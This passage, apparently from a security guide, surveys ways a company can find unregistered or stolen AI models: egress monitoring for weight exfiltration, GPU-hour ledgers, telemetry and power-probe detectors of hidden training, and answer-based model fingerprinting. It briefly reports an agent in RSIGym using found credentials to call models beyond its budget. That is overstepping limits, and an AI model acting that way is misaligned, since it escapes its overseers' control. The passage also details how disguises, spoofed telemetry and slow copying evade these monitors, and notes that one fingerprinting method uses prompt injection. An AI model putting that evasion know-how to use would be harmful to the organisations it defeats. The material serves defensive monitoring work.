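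The conditions were favorable. Automated browsers on three cloud machines in Singapore recorded the 7,311 conversations, with one agent at a time and no unrelated browsing. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to trigger each agent's special functions and discarded short text-only replies. The 0.866 score also depends on seeing all the traffic from a conversation, including content the browser fetched from other sites. With only the main connection to ChatGPT, the score was 0.824. It fell to 0.812 when the test added agents that weren't among the 50.

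Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to identify models instead of agents in a larger benchmark, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open-weight models, 100 times each, producing 60,000 recordings. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of its recall for each of the ten models), compared with 10% for guessing. The most useful measurements described bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction. These measurements alone identified the model 94% of the time.

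All ten models were fairly small, with about 3 to 15 billion weights, and ran on one laboratory server. The classifier only had to choose among these ten, and each exchange was already separated from other traffic. Adding ten more models lowered accuracy only to 92.2%. But in a test that started at 93.2%, adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced accuracy to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, reduced it to between 75% and 89%.

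On a working network, prompts, settings and hardware vary, and one laptop may have dozens of connections open at once. Pouryousef and colleagues describe the pattern as a fingerprint of the whole serving system, not just the model, so a classifier trained to recognize a model on their server might not recognize it on the insurer's. Their test with teams of agents gives some idea of how much a new setup can matter, since accuracy at recognizing a team's task fell from 83% to 52% when the agents communicated in a different arrangement from the one in training.

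The largest unknown is the false-positive rate on ordinary office traffic, which neither study measured. Suppose a company has a million connections a day, of which 1,000 go to models, and a detector catches 97.7% of those while wrongly flagging 2.3% of the rest. It would flag 977 model connections and raise about 23,000 false alarms, so only 4% of its alerts would be correct. For half of its alerts to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1%.

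The method is therefore a poor choice for searching a whole network, but it could help with a machine already under suspicion. If a server that is supposed to produce nightly reports exchanges traffic all day with an unfamiliar address, and the timing of that traffic resembles a model's, a closer look would be justified. Before using the method, the company should consider what it would also learn about users' requests. Both studies treat these techniques as attacks on privacy. About two-thirds of the time, Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of six kinds of request a user had made from the reply traffic alone.

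### Watching for weights that leave the network

Weights are large, so copying them produces a lot of outgoing traffic. A monitor can add up how much each machine sends to outside addresses and raise an alarm when the total is far above normal for that machine. The time available to react depends on the file's size and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = size in gigabytes × 8 ÷ speed in gigabits per second

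A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in:

140 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

A monitor that checks totals once an hour could easily raise its alarm after the copy is complete. If it keeps a running total and raises the alarm at 20 gigabytes, it will do so in less than three minutes, when a seventh of the file has been copied. The company can gain more time by limiting how fast its model storage can send data outside. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take 31 hours.

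Backups and video uploads also move large amounts of data, so the monitor needs a list of approved destinations. The monitor works best on machines that store valuable models and normally send little data outside the network. An alarm at 20 gigabytes on every laptop would mostly catch other transfers and miss most small models. In Censys's survey of exposed servers, about 87% of the running models were smaller than 10 gigabytes. A 5-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds to copy at full speed and looks like any other upload of that size.

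A patient thief can stay below a daily limit, so the company should also keep monthly totals for each machine. These totals won't include files copied to a portable drive or transferred between two cloud accounts without crossing the company's network. The storage log is better evidence of a cloud transfer because it records which identity read each weights file.

Outgoing traffic totals do not reveal a model that an employee brings in from a former employer. A copy transferred over the network is hard to distinguish from an ordinary model download, and one carried in on a drive leaves no network record.

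## Accounting for accelerators and what they are computing

A large model needs accelerators to run at a useful speed, however it reached the company. The company has a limited number of them, and each provides 24 hours of computing a day, so a security team can check those hours against records and investigate every hour that doesn't match. Readings from the chips can also give some idea of what they were computing.

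### A ledger of GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour. To draw up a ledger, the team first counts the company's GPUs from purchase records and a walk through the server room, then adds any rented ones from its cloud accounts. An uncounted GPU, such as one in a researcher's desktop computer, will be missing from every later figure.

The team then needs the hours assigned to approved work. On shared servers, staff usually request GPUs through a job scheduler, a program that queues work and records who had which GPU and when. The hours each GPU was busy come from telemetry, the measurements a machine reports about itself. NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry with AIPerf* describes tools that collect power, utilization, memory and temperature readings from NVIDIA GPUs.

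The ledger should count a GPU as busy if it is computing or holding more than about a gigabyte of data in memory. A model server that is waiting for requests does almost no arithmetic, so its utilization is close to zero, but it still holds the weights in memory. A forgotten server may stay in this state for months.

Suppose the insurer has 64 GPUs, which gives it 64 × 24 = 1,536 GPU-hours a day. One Tuesday, the scheduler assigned 1,210 of those hours and telemetry showed 1,130 as busy. These totals look harmless, because the GPUs seem to have done less work than the scheduler assigned. Matching the records for each GPU, minute by minute, gives a different picture:

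| | Busy | Idle | No reading | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assigned to a job | 1,070 | 130 | 10 | 1,210 |
| Not assigned | 60 | 248 | 18 | 326 |
| Total | 1,130 | 378 | 28 | 1,536 |

For 60 hours, GPUs were busy without a job. The 130 idle hours inside approved jobs had concealed this in the totals.

Maintenance records show that technicians used 14 of the 60 hours to test a repaired server. An engineer used another 22 after logging in to a server directly instead of using the scheduler. The last 24 hours come from one GPU that was busy from midnight to midnight. That is less than 2% of the day's total, but a permanently loaded model would produce the same pattern. A process search on that server can show which program is holding the GPU's memory and who started it.

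The team also needs to explain the 28 hours without readings. Monitoring software often crashes for innocent reasons, but the team can't count those hours as idle. If readings from the same GPU go missing every night, someone should find out why.

Collecting this data is routine. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) used four weeks of readings, taken once a minute, from a university cluster with 208 H100 GPUs. At that rate, the insurer would collect about 92,000 readings of each quantity a day. A utilization reading taken once a minute can miss a short burst of work, so it helps to record energy use too. The GPU keeps a running total of its energy use, and the difference between two readings includes all the energy used between them, even in short bursts.

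Even on a well-run cluster, GPUs will sometimes sit nearly idle while a job holds them. *Athanor* (2026) accounts for the GPU time in a four-day project in which AI agents trained models. Jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of the 3,315 available hours. Training took 54% of the available time, evaluation 22% and generating sample answers 17%. For 155 of the hours that jobs held them, GPUs ran at less than 10% utilization because they were waiting for the slowest answer in a batch. The team should therefore spend its effort on GPU activity outside jobs rather than on idle time within them.

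### What the ledger misses

Small models can run without the GPUs in the ledger. *ProfInfer*, a paper on a tool that measures language models as they run, reports tests on single-board computers with 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory. The analyst's model on her work machine would also be missing from the ledger unless the company counts the GPUs in laptops and desktops. Disk and process searches are a better way to find these models.

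The ledger also can't detect unapproved work inside an approved job. If an engineer has eight GPUs for a week to fine-tune the claims model and runs something else on them for two nights, the scheduler's records and the telemetry still match. AI agents can do this too. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an agent that, during an approved experiment, used credentials it had found to call models outside its permitted budget, until a separate monitor reported it.

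The method is therefore good at finding forgotten servers and models that staff start outside the scheduler. It won't find a stolen or disguised model if the person running it gets the job approved under a false description. To check the description, the team needs evidence of what the GPU is doing.

### Recognizing training from telemetry

Most research on what accelerators are computing comes from people who want to verify compliance with possible international limits on AI training. They therefore ask whether a GPU is training a model, not which model it is running. The answer can still help a company that suspects someone of secretly fine-tuning a stolen model or selling the company's computing time.

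Inference needs only a forward pass, which computes an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The program then updates the weights. This cycle leaves a pattern in the GPU's power and memory use.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognize the pattern from nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs already report. These cover utilization, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and data moving between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 for data centers. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

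Their detector works in steps:

1. It takes 30 seconds of readings and calculates 166 features from them, such as average power and how regularly it rises and falls.
2. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, decides whether the work is machine learning.
3. If it is, a second random forest decides whether the work is training. This one ignores absolute levels of power and memory and relies on patterns over time.

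Patterns over time matter because some inference is as demanding as training. When Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic across workloads, 101 of 286 non-training setups fell within the range for training. A simple rule based on that ratio would have flagged all 101 as training.

The detector was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else. It found 98.9% of the training, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. It also worked on GPU models that were missing from its training data, provided that data covered a variety of others. Detectors built with data from a single consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data-center GPUs, so one built on an office desktop may be unreliable in a company's server room.

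Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the detector in response. A detector that had learned only from undisguised work found anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the disguise. Learning from disguised examples helped a great deal. In the fairest test, the detector had learned from other disguises but not the one being tested, and it identified an average of 95.2% of the training. That average excludes the hardest group, in which the person hiding the training could study an earlier version of the detector. On the two kinds of disguise in that group, it found 43% and 87%.

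Training across several GPUs was easier to detect, partly because the GPUs have to exchange large amounts of data. The detector found at least 99.6% of it, even when it was disguised. This is encouraging for companies worried about large training runs, but fine-tuning a small model may need only one GPU and so be harder to detect.

### Readings that the operator can't change

All these results assume the telemetry is accurate. Software on the server reads the counters, and whoever controls the server can replace that software. They could report invented numbers or replay a recording of approved work, and a better classifier would not help. For an employer, this matters most when the suspect is an administrator, who may run both the servers and the monitoring. Hardware that signs its own readings could help, and a later section covers it.

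The alternative is to measure the GPU from outside. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version by running 49 workloads on a desktop computer connected to a smart plug. During ordinary work, the plug's readings rose and fell almost watt for watt with the GPU's reported power. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary machine-learning and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during several of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy. The GPU's telemetry didn't include that extra power.

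Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a more precise instrument, a current probe clamped around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. It took about ten million readings a second, in recordings of five seconds each. The 930 genuine recordings covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 open-weight models, plus 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy from the current alone, even for models it had not been trained on.

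They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. A classifier that had learned from three of the disguises found at least 99% of the training hidden by the fourth, with one exception. For that hardest disguise, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for a brief dip in current when the program updates the weights. The table gives the detection rates for it as 95% intervals across the 17 models:

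| What the classifier had learned from | Without the extra rule | With the extra rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Genuine recordings only | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| Genuine recordings and the other three disguises | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| All four disguises, but not the model being tested | 86–100% | 100% |

The extra rule makes a large difference, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after seeing which disguise got past their classifier. Someone who knows the rule might look for a way around it. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models for which the study gives figures, but a thief who isn't in a hurry might accept that.

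Somebody also has to install the probe, protect it from tampering and connect it to a recorder, and the study tested only one GPU. It would make more sense for the insurer to put a probe on a server already under suspicion than on all 64 of its GPUs.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that a power meter is a weak check for hidden work. Such work should raise energy use above the amount expected for the approved job, but the energy a calculation uses depends on the number format, the values and the chip's settings, and a meter on the power cable measures none of these.

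Suppose an approved job involves 100 units of work, and each unit uses between 8 and 12 joules. The meter has to accept any total up to 1,200 joules. If the job actually uses 800, there are 400 joules to spare. If hidden work needs only 5 joules a unit, the most that would fit is:

(12 − 8) × 100 ÷ 5 = 80 units

The full formula also allows for uncertain overheads, such as idle power, and for the machine time that the approved job leaves free. Using measurements from NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a meter might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed one because capacity is measured in the approved job's number format, and hidden work could use a faster format. Real hardware may not be able to reach this worst case, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide work equal to at least 0.41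 times capacity.

The limit dropped to 0.059 when the inspector had much more control, including being able to rerun the approved work under known settings. An employer is better placed than an international inspector because it owns the machines and can rerun its own jobs. Even so, the insurer should treat a normal electricity reading as weak evidence that a job is what its owner says it is.

### Learning only the approved work

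The classifiers described so far need examples of what they are meant to detect. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded a GPU's current while it did only its declared work and built a detector that flags anything different. This is closer to what a register needs, because the detector checks whether the work is on the list.

The declared work consisted of one small model reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle on a single H200. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, although it had been given no examples of training to learn from. Kimpson then ran it continuously on a day's recordings, raising an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false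 alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours, most of them idle, is too little data to establish a reliable rate. If that rate held, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

The detector's weak point is its recordings of approved work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the detector flagged all prompt reading. Such false alarms are inconvenient, but the team would notice them. If someone runs hidden work while the team is making the recordings, the detector can learn to accept that work and raise no alarm. The security team should supervise the recordings, then run some known unapproved work to check that the detector flags it. It should also record on several days, because a detector trained on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

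Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. The version trained on disguised examples flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of those windows, but it missed every window of the hardest-to-detect hidden training. A buyer should therefore test a classifier on its own approved work before relying on the published accuracy.

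### Five real cases and thirty false alarms

As in any search for something rare, most alarms about secret training will be false. Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs and five of them are secretly training a model. The other 995 are doing something else. If Rahman and Tajdari's detector examines each GPU once, the expected results are:

- true alarms: 5 × 0.989 ≈ 5
- false alarms: 995 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

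Only about one alarm in seven would be real, a precision of 14%. Precision was 97% in the researchers' test because well over half of the runs in it were training runs.

If the five GPUs used the hardest disguise, recall would be 43% and the detector would find about two of them. With the same 30 false alarms, precision would fall to about 7%.

Repeated checks can reduce false alarms. Suppose the company raises an alarm only when at least three of five checks are positive, as Kimpson did. If the errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm on any one GPU would fall from 3.06% to about 0.03%, and the company could expect fewer than one false alarm across all 995 GPUs. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the detector mistakes a particular simulation for training, it will probably make the same mistake on every check and raise a false alarm each time the simulation runs.

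The ledger offers a better way to reduce the number of false alarms. The team doesn't need to investigate training on a GPU that the scheduler has assigned to a registered training job, but it does need to investigate training on a GPU assigned to a model that answers customers' letters. The team can also record which approved programs regularly cause false alarms. It should tie each exception to the program's hash rather than its name, because anyone could give another program the same name to avoid detection.

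### Why covert mining is easier to recognize

Companies already search for one kind of unauthorized computing, covert cryptocurrency mining. Mining programs compete to solve mathematical puzzles and earn coins for their owners. Criminals install them on other people's machines to avoid paying for hardware and electricity.

*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) detects mining with counters built into ordinary processors, which track events such as failed memory lookups and wrongly predicted instructions. The data came from two laptops and covered the mining of 11 cryptocurrencies and 11 other demanding tasks, including video calls, games and molecular simulation. The classifier was almost perfect with five seconds of data. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) applies the same idea to GPUs, using NVIDIA's standard readings to compare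 mining with 3D rendering, a benchmark and a video game.

Mining is a favorable case for detection. Each currency uses one of a limited number of algorithms, and the mining program repeats it endlessly, which produces a steady pattern. A miner who slows down or adds other work to obscure that pattern solves fewer puzzles and earns less. Gangwal and colleagues assume that the criminal wants the highest possible profit, so their results may not hold for one willing to earn more slowly.

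Unlike a cryptominer, a hidden model can be worth running even if it leaves the GPU idle most of the time. A stolen model that answers 50 questions a day, for example, may be very valuable to the thief. Models also vary more than mining algorithms do, and their activity changes with every request.

Correctly detecting inference is also less informative than correctly detecting cryptocurrency mining. Almost no insurer has a legitimate reason to mine cryptocurrency, so confirming that mining is happening nearly completes the investigation. An insurer that runs approved models all day learns very little from confirming that inference is happening.

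### Telling one model's inference from another's

The main limit of these classifiers for an inventory is that they separate training from inference but not approved inference from unapproved inference. A forgotten server, an analyst's private model and a stolen model all mostly do inference. If an administrator replaces the registered claims model with a stolen one of similar size, a training detector should correctly classify the workload as inference both before and after.

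Kimpson's approach might catch the replacement, because it flags work that differs from the recordings, but he did not test it on inference by a second model. His detector could distinguish reading a prompt from generating an answer, which place very different demands on a GPU. Two models of similar size and design might look much more alike.

*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grouped 18 kinds of GPU work by power use and performance to help data centers manage electricity better. Some groups included programs from different fields. *Minos* also found that a language model's power use changes as it moves from reading a prompt to generating an answer. Knowing which group a GPU's work belongs to can therefore narrow down what the GPU is doing, but it can't identify a particular program.

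More detailed counters can reveal more about the model. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check claims about a model without looking at its weights. A model's calculations consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, whose sizes depend on the model's dimensions. Wave counts the arithmetic and memory traffic in each step and works out which dimensions could have produced those counts.

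Rahman and Tajdari describe Wave as identifying kinds of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but the project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes narrower tests of whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. These tests use claims 25% too high or too low, on two consumer GPUs and an H100. Under either description, Wave would have difficulty distinguishing two fine-tuned versions of the same model, because they have identical dimensions.

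The profiling software slows the model down because it interrupts the GPU to measure each step. By Rahman and Tajdari's figures, this adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so an answer that normally takes two seconds would take between 26 and 108 seconds. Anyone using the model would notice the delay, and no company could run its customer service that way.

A size check could still be useful on a single suspicious server. If the register lists a model with 8 billion weights but the check finds that the model has at least 50 billion, the entry is wrong, whatever the owner has named the process. A matching size would not identify the model, because thousands of models have about 8 billion weights.

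## Identifying a running model by its answers

A network scan has found that a contractor's machine is running a server that answers requests in OpenAI's format. The insurer's security team can send the server questions but can't log in to look at its files. The server's model list contains only "assistant-v2", a name that somebody typed in. To record the parent model in the register, the team has to work out which model produces the answers.

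### Why asking the model fails

The obvious first step is to ask the model about itself. Censys did this in its 2025 survey of exposed Ollama servers, and about 1,500 of them replied to questions about their prompt or purpose. One reply described the model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, but OpenAI offered GPT-4 only as a hosted service. The server may have been running one of OpenAI's smaller open-weight models, or another company's model that had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and the reply isn't enough to determine which.

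About one in eight replies to the question about the prompt gave the name DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The full model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but only 0.35% of the models running on these servers were larger than 100 gigabytes. Most of those replies presumably came from small versions, which DeepSeek made by training other developers' models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, on R1's answers. An organization that copied these replies into its register would often record the wrong parent model.

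In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) also found that models misidentified themselves under controlled conditions. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its maker. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, although the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi. Only one of the 42 models they tested correctly gave its exact version. They attribute most of these errors to training on text generated by other models, usually OpenAI's.

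Newer models still misidentify themselves. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. The operator can also put any name in the system prompt, the standing instructions a program sends with each question. When Tian put a false name there, every model gave it.

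### Three questions that need different tests

| Question | When the insurer would ask it | Test | What the insurer compares the answers with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which known model is this? | A scan finds an unlisted server | Classify the answers to chosen prompts | Stored answers from many models |
| Is this the approved model? | Someone may have replaced a registered model | Compare two sets of answers | New answers from the approved model |
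| Does this model descend from a particular parent? | The parent has a flaw, or someone may have stolen it | Measure how often the two models agree | The parent and several unrelated models |

All three tests need only text answers from the suspect server. If the team can get the weights file, the methods in the next section are usually better.

### Which known model is this?

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, which sends a model eight prompts to identify it. They chose prompts that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently under different settings. Some ask about the model's training, some ask for something it should refuse, and some mix languages. The wording of a refusal varies between models but changes little with the system prompt. "Who created you?" is useful even when the model answers incorrectly, because the wrong answer can be just as distinctive.

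A small neural network then reads all eight answers and picks one of 42 models. It was right more than 95% of the time in simulated applications with varied system prompts and settings. But this version always picks one of the 42, all from 2024 or earlier, so it would misidentify a newer model. A second version compares the answers with a database of signatures. The insurer could add its approved models to the database without retraining the network.

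A more recent method is to ask the model for random numbers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each is biased in its own way. When Tian asked one of Google's Gemma models for a random digit in a new conversation, it chose 3 in 94% of cases. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a tool that uses these biases to identify models. From one string of eight "random" digits, IRIS identified which of 17 models had produced it 68% of the time. With 32 strings, it was right 98% of the time.

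Asking for longer strings didn't reliably help, so the team should send more requests instead. This doesn't work if the server's temperature is zero, because the server returns the same string every time. Neither tool can identify a model that isn't in its library, such as a privately fine-tuned one.

### Is this the approved model?

The register lists a model for each of the insurer's own servers, and the team has a copy of the approved weights. The team can load the copy on another machine and check whether both machines give the same range of answers. Individual answers will differ because models usually choose their words partly at random.

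Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They sent 25 prompts to each model, about ten times each, and measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they match. The test statistic is:

D = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

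If answers within each set match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sets match at only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the team can shuffle all the answers into two random groups a thousand times, recalculating D each time. If only ten shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.01, so a difference this large would be rare if the two machines ran the same model with the same settings.

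In simulations, the test detected a typical quantized or watermarked version 77% of the time. It always detected a swap between unrelated models but caught only about three-quarters of swaps between similar Llama models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them didn't match those from the published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

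This sensitivity is partly a drawback for a register, because a mismatch doesn't prove that the model is different. When Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare companies hosting the same open-weight model, it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs because the companies used different quantization or software. The insurer should therefore run its copy at the same precision as the server, with the same system prompt and temperature.

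Tian found a more serious problem, which is that a model's answers change over a long conversation. When the approved model's answers came from new conversations and the server's came from late in a long one, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a mismatch in 55% to 100% of trials across all nine models Tian tried.

Tian's own test, LINEUP, gives both models the same conversation. It requests four answers from the approved model, adds the suspect answer, and ranks all five by how typical they are of the approved model. A genuine answer is equally likely to land in any of the five places, so a single last place is weak evidence, and the test combines ranks from several turns. After four turns, it caught 81% of the conversations in which a cheaper model had replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, and it falsely flagged 5.6% of genuine conversations. The 16 extra calls cost about 45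 cents for Sonnet.

LINEUP also works for hosted models whose weights the insurer doesn't have, provided the insurer can query the developer's service directly. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) works for these models too, and needs only the ability to query both services. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools the two models choose instead of what they write.

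Such checks are worthwhile for programs that buy model access from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 of these services. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. An employee who relies on a reseller's description could therefore list the wrong model in the register without knowing it.

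### Does this model descend from a particular parent?

Now suppose the team suspects that the contractor's server runs a fine-tuned copy of the insurer's claims model. A fine-tuned copy differs from the original, so an equality test would show a difference whether or not the suspicion is right. The team instead needs to know whether the two models are more alike than unrelated models would be.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure this with the next token, the word or fragment with which a model continues a short text. They use random texts with no obvious continuation, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" the same way. The agreement between two models is:

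agreement = prompts on which both give the same next token ÷ all prompts

There is no fixed level of agreement that proves descent. The test therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which are similar in purpose but known not to be its parent. Here are invented results for 1,000 prompts:

| Suspect compared with | Same next token | Agreement | z | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
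| Claims model | 420 | 0.42 | | |
| Control A | 370 | 0.37 | 2.29 | 0.011 |
| Control B | 340 | 0.34 | 3.69 | 0.0001 |
| Control C | 310 | 0.31 | 5.11 | below 0.000001 |

The z column expresses the gap between the claims model and each control in units of the random variation to be expected with this many prompts. If *m* is the average of the two agreements and *T* is the number of prompts, then:

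z = (agreement with parent − agreement with control) ÷ √(2*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *T*)

For control A, *m* is 0.395, which gives 0.05 ÷ 0.0219 ≈ 2.29. If the suspect were no closer to the claims model than to control A, a gap this large would appear about 1.1% of the time.

The claims model counts as the parent only if it beats every control. Because there are three comparisons, the test uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets stricter thresholds for the smaller p-values. The smallest must be at most 0.05 ÷ 3, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 2, and the largest at most 0.05. All three pass, so the test reports a match.

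Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections totaling more than 600 models, each with at most 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall was 80% to 90%.

A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but two models can also agree because their developers trained them on similar data. Using more prompts doesn't solve this. In the larger collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models.

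The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included many specialized models. The example uses only three controls to keep the arithmetic short, but a real test of a claims model needs more, preferably including other insurance or document-summarizing models.

### More candidates, more false matches

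The contractor's server might descend from any of 20 models that the insurer cares about. Suppose the team tests each one separately at the usual 5% level and none is the parent. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Dividing the threshold by 20 brings this chance back to about 5%. But the threshold is then 0.0025, so the match in the example, with its p-value of 0.011, is no longer significant. The team would need more prompts to detect the same relationship.

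Nikolić and colleagues avoid most of this loss by first finding which candidate or control model agrees with the suspect most often. If that model is a control, the test reports no match. If it is a candidate, the test checks whether it beats all the others.

The error rate applies to each server tested, so a team that tests 200 unrelated servers at the 5% level should expect about ten false matches. This test, like traffic analysis, is therefore best kept for servers already under suspicion. Repeating the test with new prompts removes most chance matches, but not those caused by similar training data.

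### Newer tests of descent

Random prompts are inefficient because most of them reveal little about a model's origin. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, instead construct prompts for one particular parent model. Their method, LLMPrint, uses prompt injection (text that overrides a model's usual instructions) to make the parent slightly more likely to output one word than another, such as "river" rather than "lamp". Because this preference is slight, an unrelated model is about as likely to have the opposite one. The test uses a set of 300 such prompts and counts how many of the parent's preferences the suspect model shares.

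Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on about 700 fine-tuned or quantized versions of five open-weight models. Using only text answers, it recognized 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned versions, depending on the parent model, and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. Making the prompts takes about 60 GPU-hours and requires the parent's weights, which the insurer has for its own model. Each check takes 30,000 short requests, because the team has to send every prompt about 100 times to measure a preference.

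*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by checking whether they make the same mistakes. Identical mistakes on two exam papers suggest copying more strongly than identical correct answers do. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the parent model consistently and confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the parent's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, from the same company but not descended from that parent, matched on 10. A check took 38 seconds.

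They also ran older tests on the same 56 models. The table shows the share of related pairs that each test found when the researchers set its false-positive rate at 1%:

| Test | Ordinary settings | Varied prompts and settings |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLMPrint | 7.1% | 0% |
| LLMmap | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| Nikolić and colleagues' test | 19.4% | 22.6% |
| Stemma | 87.8% | 93.5% |

The results for LLMPrint are far below those that Hu and colleagues reported. Part of the reason is probably the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. In many comparisons, the parent received plain text and the descendant received text in a chat template. When every model received plain text, Stemma found 89.8% of related pairs and the best older test found 81.6%. The insurer should therefore send its prompts to both models in the same format where it can. Most chat services add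 a template automatically, which is a good reason to prefer Stemma for an unknown server. But Stemma's developers designed the comparison, so the insurer should first try Stemma on a few of its own fine-tuned models.

LLMmap's low score is less surprising, since Pasquini and colleagues built it to name a model's version, not to trace its descent.

Sometimes the team can't send prompts and has only text the suspect model already wrote. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for this case, but the test needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistent results. A folder of the contractor's letters would probably be too small.

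### What blurs the result

A change in how a server runs a model can look like a change of model, depending on how the test scores answers. In Tian's experiments on local models, a version of LINEUP that used a classifier to recognize models' writing styles raised false alarms in 0% to 14% of conversations after a change in temperature, an added system prompt or a reduction to 8-bit weights, compared with 5% to 7% when nothing had changed. Another version, which used the exact probability of each word, rejected the genuine model every time its temperature changed. The classifier is the better choice for a register, which has to record which model is running rather than its precise settings.

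Heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's descent even when nobody intends it to. Most of the descendants that LLMPrint missed had become much worse at general tasks. The missed descendants of Mistral 7B, for example, scored about 20% lower on standard benchmarks. A model that has changed this much may also have lost its parent's flaws, but the insurer still wants to know if the parent was stolen.

Earlier answers in a conversation also affect the style of later ones, because a model tends to imitate the text before it. Tian's classifier recognized 97% of a DeepSeek model's answers as not coming from Claude Sonnet when DeepSeek had written every answer in the conversation. When Sonnet had written the first four answers, that figure fell to 72%. A team that reads only stored conversations could therefore miss a change of model partway through.

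A router causes a different difficulty, since it sends some requests to one model and some to another. If only one request in ten goes to a second model, a test with eight prompts has a 43% chance of never reaching it. Even a request that does reach it may get an answer that the first model could have given. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the second model, *q* the share of its answers that are clearly unlike the first model's, and δ the chance of missing it that the team will accept. If the first model almost never gives such an answer, the number of requests needed is:

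requests = ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (ε × *q*)

With ε at 0.1, *q* at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, the team needs 60 requests. It needs twice as many if the router sends half as many requests to the second model, and about four times as many if the two models' answers largely overlap.

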